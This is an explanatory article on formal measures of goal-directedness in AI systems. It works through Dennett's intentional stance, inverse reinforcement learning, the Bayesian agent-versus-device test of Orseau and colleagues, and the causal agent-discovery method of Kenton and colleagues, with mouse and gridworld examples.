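# Measuring goal-directedness relative to an observer's stated choices

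## What a measure of goal-directedness needs from its observer

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves some outcome, as when a mouse's turns in a maze help it reach the cheese. Philosophers and biologists have long debated the idea. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals, and over the past decade they have proposed several formal ways to measure it. A measure takes a description of a system, or a record of what the system did, and returns a verdict: a probability, a score, or a yes or no. An observer must first decide where the system ends, which goals to consider, and what to compare the goal hypothesis against. Anything the observer must settle before a measure can give a verdict is a *reference choice*.

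### Dennett's stances

Much of this work starts from an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which asks how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of nature to calculate the machine's future states from its current one, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the opponent attributes certain information and goals to the machine and works out the most rational move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the day could no longer be predicted in practice by the first two methods. He also thought it made no difference whether one calls the attributed states "beliefs and desires" or something more cautious, because the predictions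 are the same.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three cases from Dennett that show when the intentional stance is useful. Newtonian physics directly gives the parabola along which a stone falls, whereas a desire to reach the ground would not explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. It can be described as a device, meaning a system described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, with no reference to a goal ("If the temperature is below the setting, start heating"), or as an agent ("Keep the temperature close to the setting").

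For the last case, Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The network only reacts to the current board, so an observer can have reason to take the intentional stance toward a system that does no planning.

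In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone's strategy for predicting it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that this does not make goals a matter of taste. Although the observer chooses whether to adopt the intentional stance, how well it predicts is an objective fact. Robert Nozick had suggested a hard case, Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett replied that they would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market, and predicting each particle's motion would not reveal what those movements have in common.

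### Why "as if" is too cheap

Dennett also saw that the stance can succeed too easily. An interpreter could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as the lectern does. If that were enough to make it an intentional system, everything would be one. Dennett objected that the stance gives the audience no new prediction here, because the interpreter already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to fit.

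Stating the same problem mathematically requires two definitions. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, sees a piece of cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and moves left or right. One policy for the mouse is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

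A *utility function* expresses a candidate goal by assigning a number to each outcome, for example +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Under that function, the policy just described averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, a mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 1, and a mouse that moves at random averages 0. The units are arbitrary, because replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a > 0, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). When the function scores single steps, researchers usually call it a reward function.

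*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If a mouse keeps going to the cheese, for example, it probably finds the cheese rewarding. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing earlier, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

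The starkest member of the set is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, namely nothing, so every policy is optimal, including whichever one the system follows. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem, which makes the point exact. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

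$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0.$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under the policy, $P_a$ holds those probabilities when the system takes action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state, so the inequality requires that no single departure from the policy lead, on average, to states of higher value. If R is zero, the left side is zero for any policy. If R is a constant c, every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ), so every action leads to the same average value and the left side is again zero.

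More observation can remove some of the ambiguity, which Amin and Singh trace to three sources. The first is the constant reward. The second is the choice of units, which they regard as superficial because the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same behaviour in every environment. The third is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that differ in more than their units. If the cheese always lies to the left, a mouse that runs left may be after the cheese or may favour the left, and the experimenter can find out which by moving the cheese. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward, up to its units.

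The constant reward remains consistent with the behavior in all of these experiments. Amin and Singh define success so that an algorithm may give any answer when the true reward is constant. They had little choice, because an indifferent system may behave in any way, including exactly like a system that cares about something. Ng and Russell instead preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, a sensible preference that comes from the observer. The difficulty is still standard in the field. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed and names the all-zero reward among its solutions.

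Banning constant rewards does not solve the problem. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, using the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. A utility function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does in that situation, and 0 otherwise, makes twitching the only optimal behaviour. Requiring the goal to single out the observed behaviour would therefore exclude constant functions, which make every behaviour optimal, but not this one. This function fails by Dennett's standard, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy, so it cannot be used to predict anything new.

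*Math for AI safety* sets out a well-known theorem that if a system's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the system behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Coherence alone doesn't show that a system pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because a utility function could rank that history above all others. A useful measure therefore has to restrict which utility functions count, or penalise contrived ones.

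An ordinary goal can also become trivial in some settings. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. A mouse that seeks the black hole then acts no differently from one that wanders at random.

### Probability, entropy and intervention

The measures also use standard tools, including *Bayes' rule*, which makes an observer's updated probability for a hypothesis proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the probability the observer gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

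Suppose one hypothesis is that the mouse goes for the cheese, succeeding with probability 0.8 on each trial, and the other is that it goes left with probability 0.8 wherever the cheese is. The cheese lies left, left, then right, and the mouse goes left, left, then right. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 under the cheese hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the left hypothesis. An observer with equal priors then gives the cheese hypothesis probability 0.512/(0.512 + 0.128) = 0.8, while one who gave it a prior of 0.1 reaches about 0.31 on the same evidence. If the cheese had been on the left all three times, the likelihoods would have been equal and neither observer's probabilities would have changed. Ramachandran and Amir applied this kind of reasoning to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, deriving a probability distribution over reward functions from prior knowledge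 and an expert's actions.

The figure of 0.8 in this example is also an assumption. To predict actions from a goal, the observer needs a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how the agent pursues its goal, such as that it chooses the best action except for occasional errors. If the observer had assumed that the mouse never errs, a single wrong turn would have permanently ruled out the cheese as its goal. An observer who also allows systematic errors has a worse problem, because one goal pursued badly can look just like another pursued well.

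Long records of behaviour have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn products into sums. The unit for natural logarithms is the *nat*. A prediction that gave probability 0.8 to what happened scores log 0.8 = −0.22 nats, and a coin-flip prediction scores log ½ = −0.69. Scores closer to zero are better. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a policy is, and is the average of these log-probabilities with the sign reversed. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an entropy of 0.50 nats per decision, a mouse moving at random has 0.69, and one that always heads for the cheese has 0.

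A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. For the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues draw the cheese's position S, the mouse's movement D, and T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow runs from S to D, because the mouse reacts to what it sees, and arrows run from both S and D to T. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows leading into it. If we see the 0.8 mouse go left, the chance that it gets the cheese is 0.8, because its movement is evidence that the cheese is on the left. If we instead pick the mouse up and put it on the left, written do(D = left), the chance falls to 0.5, because the movement no longer depends on the cheese's position.

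### The reference choices

Each example above had an answer only after someone had made several choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) groups four such choices under the term "reference frame". The measures require a few more.

- The system's boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and a thermostat may or may not include the boiler it switches.
- The variables are the features of the world that the description records, such as where the cheese lies and which way the mouse moves.
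- The candidate goals are the utility functions that the observer is prepared to consider.
- The behaviour model is the assumption that turns each of those goals into predicted actions.
- The rival explanation is whatever the goal has to out-predict, such as pure chance or a device.
- The priors are the probabilities that the observer gives the hypotheses before seeing any behaviour.
- The conditions of the test are the situations in which the observer watches the system, including any interventions.

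These choices constrain one another. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. An observer cannot distinguish these goals using a graph whose only outcome variable is "gets the cheese or not", so the choice of variables limits how precisely anyone can state the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such puzzles that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Dennett could accept most of that. Once two observers agree on a model, its fit is a fact about the system, and they will get the same score. Whether anything besides convenience favours one model over another remains an open question.

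## Comparing an agent description with a device description by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's question of which stance predicts better into a calculation. The observer calculates how probable the system's behaviour would be if the system were pursuing a goal, and how probable if it were a device. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. The result depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions as well as on the system, which is why the paper is subtitled *A Relative Definition of Agency*. They take the system's boundary for granted, assuming that an input arrives and an output leaves at every time step and that the observer knows which is which.

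### Two mixtures and an even prior

An observer who suspects that a system is a device usually doesn't know which device, and so has to list candidates. Each device d is a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs so far and gives a probability for every possible next output. The observer gives each device a weight $w_d$, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the predictions:

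$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_{d} w_d\, d(y\mid x).$$

Here y is the sequence of outputs, x is the sequence of inputs, and d(y | x) is the probability that device d would have produced those outputs given those inputs. This kind of weighted average, called a *mixture*, is never much worse than its best member, because $M_d$ is at least $w_d$ times d(y | x) for every device on the list. For example, the mixture's log-probability is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, below that of a device with weight 1/4, however long the record grows.

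The agent mixture has the same form, but the list contains utility functions:

$$M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y\mid x).$$

The observer needs two models to get probabilities from a utility function u. A model of the environment shows which actions have the highest long-run value under u, and a behaviour model turns that ranking into a policy $\pi_u$. In the general version of the formalism, the agent may start out uncertain about its environment and learn about it by Bayes' rule.

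Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal priors of one half, which cancel:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{\tfrac12 M_g}{\tfrac12 M_d+\tfrac12 M_g}=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

The probability that the system is a device is one minus the probability that it is an agent. Bayes' rule also ranks individual devices and goals, so an observer who concludes that the system is an agent learns which goal on the list fits best.

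In principle, the lists could contain every computable device and reward function, with shorter programs getting larger weights, but the experiments use short, hand-made lists.

### An agent that errs at random

For the behaviour model, Orseau and colleagues chose the *epsilon-greedy* policy, a common one in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If there are A possible actions and k of them are tied for best, then

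$$\pi_{u,\epsilon}(\text{action})=\begin{cases}(1-\epsilon)/k & \text{if the action is among the best,}\\ \epsilon/(A-k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is. Instead of guessing, Orseau and colleagues treat every ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them. Suppose the system took a best action on $T^+$ of its T steps and some other action on the remaining $T^-$. The part of the likelihood that involves ε is then $(1-\epsilon)^{T^+}\epsilon^{T^-}$, and its average is a standard integral, the Beta function:

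$$\int_0^1(1-\epsilon)^{T^+}\epsilon^{T^-}d\epsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

The full likelihood $\pi_u$ is this number multiplied by 1/k for every step on which the system took a best action and by 1/(A − k) for every other step. Suppose a system has four possible moves at each step, exactly one of which is best, and makes the best move on four of five steps. The integral gives 1/(6 × 5) = 1/30, and the single error contributes a factor of 1/3, for a likelihood of 1/90. Chance would give (1/4)⁵, or 1/1024. These five moves are about eleven times more likely under the goal than under chance, even though the observer assumed nothing about the system's reliability.

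The factor 1/k also handles the all-zero reward function. Every action is then among the best, so the model gives them all equal probability and predicts no better than chance. A Bayesian observer therefore gains nothing by treating the system as an indifferent agent. But the formula does not rule out contrived goals, such as one that rewards a twitching creature for exactly the twitches it makes. A model with that goal predicts the creature's behavior perfectly, so only a low weight $w_u$ can count against it.

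### The gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world of square cells and walls. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right, and red, green, blue and magenta balloons sit at fixed positions. The agent list contains four goals, one per balloon, each with weight 1/4. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else.

The devices see much less than the agents. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A rule that fixes one of four moves for each context can take 4²⁴ forms, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Devices may also err, so in each context the observer averages over all possible probabilities for the four moves. If context c came up $T_c$ times, and the triangle made move i on $T_{c,i}$ of them, the mixture is

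$$M_d=\prod_c \frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}.$$

The mixture is equivalent to a simpler counting rule. When a context has come up n times and move i followed on $n_i$ of them, the mixture gives that move probability ($n_i$ + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. On the first visit every move has probability 1/4. If the triangle always makes the same move there, that move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. Habits therefore become easy to predict, but the observer has to learn the habit separately in each context.

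Orseau and colleagues report *negative log-likelihoods*, which are log-probabilities with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
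| Changing target midway, goal switches allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Changing target midway, one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. For the straight path it is 6.85 nats, which makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The paper leaves out a useful baseline, guessing each move with probability 1/4, which adds 1.39 nats per step to the score. Guessing would score 34.66 on the 25 circling steps, so the four balloon goals together predict the circling slightly worse than chance.

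The roundabout route is the most informative success because the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. A wrong move either takes the triangle away from the balloon, so that it needs another step to make up for it, or leaves it where it was. The triangle therefore made between 15 and 30 wrong moves to use 30 extra steps, which means it made a best move between 55% and 77% of the time. On a long route through walls, that was enough to make the agent description nearly 100,000 times as probable as the device description.

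The wall-following figures are inconsistent. The third row of the paper's tables gives the negative logarithm of each hypothesis's final probability. When one hypothesis is much more probable, the other's entry should equal the gap between the two likelihood scores, and it does for the straight path, the roundabout route and the change of target. For wall-following the gap is 45.55 − 20.09 = 25.46, but the table has 17.24, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The error doesn't change the conclusion, since a gap of 17.24 nats would still favour the device by about 30 million to one.

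The table has a smaller discrepancy for circling, where the scores of 37.48 and 18.01 differ by 19.47 but the printed difference is 19.40. The device score of 18.01 is probably the error. If the triangle circles through four contexts, visiting three of them six times and the fourth seven times, the device mixture comes to (1/84)³ × 1/120. Its negative logarithm is 18.08, and 37.48 − 18.08 = 19.40. The random trajectory allows a fuller check because Orseau and colleagues list how often each move followed each context, and those counts reproduce the device score of 141.64.

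### What the verdicts depend on

The prior of one half matters least of the choices, though it looks the most arbitrary. To reach the opposite verdict, an observer would have to start with a probability that the triangle is an agent below about 1 in 900 for the straight path, and below about 1 in 98,000 for the roundabout route. The result is close only for the random walk, where the device hypothesis ends with a probability of 0.92. An observer who began more than 92% confident that the triangle is an agent would still favour that hypothesis afterwards.

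Neither description fits the random walk well. The observer has assumed that every trajectory comes from one of the two mixtures, so a triangle that moves at random has to be classed as an agent or a device. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would score about 138.6 on 100 steps, better than either mixture. If the observer added pure chance as a third hypothesis and gave all three equal priors, chance would get roughly 95% of the probability. The 92% in favour of a device shows only that the device mixture fits the noise less badly than the agent mixture does.

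**Candidate goals.** Orseau and colleagues write that one may be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that its behaviour seems to lose its agency when described as a simple reaction to a wall ahead. Their calculation doesn't test this claim, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The agent score of 45.55 shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon.

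Adding the goal would have made the verdict depend on how the goal was worded. If the utility function only penalises bumping into walls, all four moves are equally good in open space, so each has probability 1/4 under this goal, and the device very probably still wins. If the utility function instead rewards the triangle for going straight on until it meets a wall and then turning, the triangle makes the single best move every time. The general formalism allows such a goal because its utility functions may depend on the whole history. With five equally weighted goals, the agent mixture would then score at most log 5 + log 101 = 6.22 on a path of 100 steps, against 20.09 for the device, so the agent mixture would win.

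The second goal is the device's own rule rewritten as a reward. It scores higher than the device mixture because its weight is 1/5, while the mixture divides its weight among trillions of rules. Orseau and colleagues warned that "everything may look like an agent" if every device can be represented as an agent and the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the computation that turns a goal into actions. For a prior that penalizes devices for computing time, they propose doubling the penalty on a goal's length. This is a reasonable fix, but they offer no argument for doubling rather than using some other factor.

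The paper's result depends most on the assumption about how long goals last. In one trajectory, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent must keep one goal throughout, its score is 92.14, far worse than the device's 64.49, and the odds favour a device by about a trillion to one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had pointed out in 2009 that people often change goals partway through. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues used a *switching prior*, under which the agent changes goal at time t with probability 1/(t + 1). The agent's score then drops to 30.30, and the odds favour an agent by hundreds of trillions to one.

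The switching prior lowers the log probability of the agent description only slightly if the system never changes goals. The probability of no change in t steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1), a reduction of 3.9 nats after 50 steps. A change at step t lowers the log probability by about log(t + 1) + log 4, or 4.4 nats at step 20. Without the switching prior, the walk to the second balloon looks like a long run of errors in pursuing the first, which lowers it far more. If a system changed goals every few steps, the reductions would soon cancel the agent description's advantage, so the method still requires goals to be fairly stable.

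Orseau and colleagues used the switching prior only for this trajectory, and say that it makes little difference to the others. An observer who can't decide between the two versions can include both in the agent mixture, each with weight one half. That adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the better score, and the agent description still fits much better than the device description. In a Bayesian comparison, including a doubtful hypothesis often worsens the score only slightly, while leaving out the right one often worsens it a great deal. The same holds for devices, but nobody extended the device list in a comparable way, such as by adding a device that changes its rule midway.

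Averaging over every error rate ε up to 1 includes values near 1, where the "agent" almost always avoids its best action. Suppose there are two actions, one of them best, and the system takes the other one five times in a row. The formula gives this sequence a probability of 1/6, the same as for five best actions in a row, while chance gives it 1/32. Consistently running away from the cheese therefore counts as strong evidence that the cheese is the goal. More actions weaken the effect, because the model spreads the errors over all the inferior ones. With four actions, one of them best, the agent model predicts steady avoidance better than chance does only from the eighth step on.

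This happens because Orseau and colleagues excluded the best actions from the agent's errors so that they could do the integral in closed form. In the usual definition of epsilon-greedy, an erring agent picks uniformly from all actions, including the best, so ε = 1 means acting at random. The five avoidances would then have probability 1/192, well below chance. Some observers may want avoidance to count, on the grounds that a system which reliably misses a target must be tracking it. The score of MacDermott and colleagues also counts avoidance, which they think fits the idea of measuring whether a system's performance is an accident. But "wants the cheese" and "wants to get away from the cheese" lead to opposite predictions about what else the mouse will do, so an observer would do better to list them as separate goals.

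The model also treats errors as independent of each other and all inferior moves as equally likely. In the gridworld, the agent hypothesis assumes that the triangle knows the whole map, because the observer solves for the best route from every position. A triangle that wanted the blue balloon but didn't know about a shortcut would take the same long route every time, and the model would treat this as independent errors that happened to match. Rajcic and Søgaard ask that a measure distinguish whether a system is directed towards a goal from its capacity to reach it, but the single number ε mixes the two.

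### Two objections from *Discovering Agents*

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, describe the method as a test of whether an objective function allows an observer to compress a system's behaviour. This is apt because the negative log-likelihood of the behaviour under a given model is also the length of its shortest code under that model. They raise two problems. First, when there are only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, every policy already has a description too short to compress. Second, the method uses only the system's actual behaviour, so an observer may mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so is optimal for reducing the flow of water.

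Kenton and colleagues' own example of a mouse is a good test of the complaint about compression. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9, and the mouse chooses without seeing it. Going right is therefore the best action for a mouse that wants cheese. Suppose an observer watches T runs in which the mouse goes right r times. A device with two possible outputs and nothing to react to has the likelihood

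$$M_d=\frac{r!\,(T-r)!}{(T+1)!}=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{r}},$$

and the closed form for the agent gives the same expression. The two hypotheses tie for every possible record, and the probability of an agent stays at one half even if the mouse goes right a thousand times in a row. In this setting the objection is exactly correct.

The tie between the agent and device hypotheses breaks when the likely location of the cheese varies between runs. Suppose the experimenter makes the left square likelier on 50 of 100 runs and the right square likelier on the other 50, and the mouse knows which arrangement is in force. If the mouse always goes to the likelier side, the agent hypothesis has likelihood 1/101. A device needs a separate habit for each arrangement, so its likelihood is 1/51 × 1/51, and the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 96%. If the mouse instead goes right on all 100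 runs, the device likelihood is unchanged, but 50 of the runs are errors under the agent hypothesis, and the odds favour a device by more than 10²⁷ to one. An agent description uses one goal to predict behaviour in several situations, so Bayes' rule can distinguish it from a device description only when the record covers more than one situation.

The same arithmetic applies to the rock. Suppose it can either stay put or shift, and an observer sees it stay put 50 times. If the observer records no inputs, the two hypotheses tie again, so the rock doesn't pass as an agent. If the observer instead records five different water levels, ten times each, the device mixture has to learn the rock's output separately for each level, and its likelihood is (1/11)⁵. The agent's likelihood is 1/51, because staying put is best at every level, so the odds in favour of an agent are about 3,000 to one. The objection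 is correct, and recording irrelevant inputs makes the problem worse.

The error comes partly from the device list, which has no entry for a thing that ignores its inputs. If the observer gives half the device weight to such an entry, the probability of an agent falls from nearly 1 to about two thirds. It doesn't fall below one half, because "blocks the pipe" and "never moves" predict the same thing as long as the pipe stays the same. Widening the pipe enough that a blocker would have to move would distinguish the two, because the rock would stay where it was. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

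Orseau and colleagues never moved the balloons in their experiments, and the simulator lets the experimenter dictate the triangle's moves. A script that replays the straight path to the magenta balloon would therefore be rated 99.9% likely to be an agent, the same as a planner that had found the path itself. The weakness is more in the test conditions than in the use of Bayes' rule, since the formalism allows an observer to move the balloons and add the new trajectories to the record, which would expose the script at once.

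No amount of such data would settle one disagreement. Orseau and colleagues hold that AlphaGo's policy network strongly invites the intentional stance, although it only reacts to the board. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because its designers have frozen it and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They count the policy and its training process together as the agent, as they do a thermostat and its designers. An observer who wants to predict the next move at Go will prefer Orseau and colleagues' view, while one who wants to know what would happen if the rules changed has reason to prefer Kenton and colleagues'.

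### Later versions

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is the closest successor, but it evaluates a complete policy instead of a record of moves. It compares two ways of sampling a policy. Uniform sampling draws from all possible policies with equal probability. Reward-based sampling draws a reward function at random and then picks a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that function. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under reward-based sampling divided by its probability under uniform sampling. Calculating this ratio directly requires an impractical sum over all reward functions, but Bayes' rule allows it to be calculated without the sum. If a fair coin decides which sampling method to use, and P is the probability that a given policy came from reward-based sampling, then the ratio equals P/(1 − P). Xu and Rivera generate many policies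 by both methods and train a classifier to estimate P.

The uniform lottery replaces the device mixture, and Xu and Rivera call it a rough approximation of a definition they consider more elegant. The substitution changes which behaviour looks purposeful. When any reward function may be a goal, an optimal policy in a small deterministic world typically travels to a rewarding region and then loops through it forever. A goal-directed policy can therefore run in circles, which is the paper's prototype of device-like behaviour in the gridworld.

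Xu and Rivera's experiments used randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always choose to stay where it was. The classifier could tell the two kinds of policy apart using simple features. Policies that stayed put less often, and that passed through states with more exits, scored as more goal-directed. In less structured worlds, with random transition probabilities, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that the optimal policies were spread almost uniformly over the possibilities, which leaves a classifier very little evidence for telling the two kinds apart. This is a practical consequence of Ng and Russell's result, because if every reward function is a candidate and none has a higher prior, being optimal for one of them hardly distinguishes a policy from one chosen at random.

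Xu and Rivera also tested the classifier in a simulated taxi game. They took trained policies and, in about half of the states where a policy stayed put, replaced that action with a move elsewhere. A good policy should remain in a rewarding state, so this change should have made the policies look less goal-directed. Instead, the classifier rated them higher than policies trained on the game's ordinary reward. This surprised Xu and Rivera, who call these tests inconclusive. The most likely explanation is that the classifier had learned to detect frequent movement, which was correlated with goal-directedness in its training data. The original method is slower but avoids this risk because it computes each likelihood directly from the stated goals.

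Other researchers kept Dennett's idea but changed parts of the method. MacDermott and colleagues replaced the epsilon-greedy model with one derived from the principle of maximum entropy, and applied it to arbitrary variables in a causal graph. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) checked whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with an interpretation as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing predictions. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, Simon McGregor (listed as McGregor McGill in the byline of *Agents and Devices*), timorl and Virgo (2024) attributed states that combine beliefs with desires to systems with inputs and outputs. Their framework covers some forms of limited reasoning that an epsilon-greedy agent can't represent.

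Fewer papers have examined the assumption that the observer already knows the system's boundaries. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) addresses it by having a learning system work out from a raw stream of observations which part of an environment is an agent and what that agent is trying to do. However, the paper assumes that the environment contains an agent, which is what the comparison with devices was meant to test.

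## Finding agents in a causal graph by changing how the world works

A script that replays a path to a balloon can look like an agent as long as nobody moves the balloon. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew it, the firm would probably change its price, whereas the rock in the pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe.

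The definition lets researchers search for agents through a series of experiments. Its practical purpose is to check the causal graphs that safety researchers often draw of AI systems. They mark some variables in a graph as an agent's decisions and goals, then use the graph to work out what the agent has an incentive to influence. Researchers had often just assumed that these graphs were accurate. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how to tell whether they are.

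### The mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* works through the example of the mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice added. The mouse chooses left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it can slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its chance of success is therefore 0.7, against 0.3 if it chooses left. In general,

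$$\Pr(\text{cheese}\mid\text{choose right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

The product is positive when p and q are on the same side of ½, so right is the better choice exactly then.

| p (lands where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
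| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

If an experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will switch from going right to going left, while a mouse that just has a habit of going right will keep doing so.

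The experimenter has to pick a change that alters the mouse's best choice. The table shows that more slippery ice would make the mouse adapt only if the mouse slips more often than not, although a forum summary by Kenton and colleagues gives it as another change that would work. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.60 makes the cheese harder to get but doesn't change the best choice, so a perfectly rational mouse would not respond.

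Moving the cheese also broke the tie in the Bayesian comparison of agent and device. The causal method adds a systematic account of which changes to make and what to conclude from the responses.

### Mechanism variables

The graph of a single run has three *object-level* variables: the mouse's choice D, its new position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U. Each object-level variable also has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that sets how it responds to its direct causes. Here $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness p, $\tilde U$ is the cheese distribution q, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed this kind of graph for games in which the modeller already knows who the players are. Kenton and colleagues removed the labels for decisions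 and utilities so that an experimenter could try to recover them.

An experimenter can intervene at either level. Moving the mouse to the left in the middle of a run changes X but not the mouse's policy, because the mouse had no warning. Roughening the ice before a long series of runs changes $\tilde X$, and the mouse has time to learn that it now slips less. To measure the policy $\tilde D$, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and records its choices over many runs (strictly, infinitely many).

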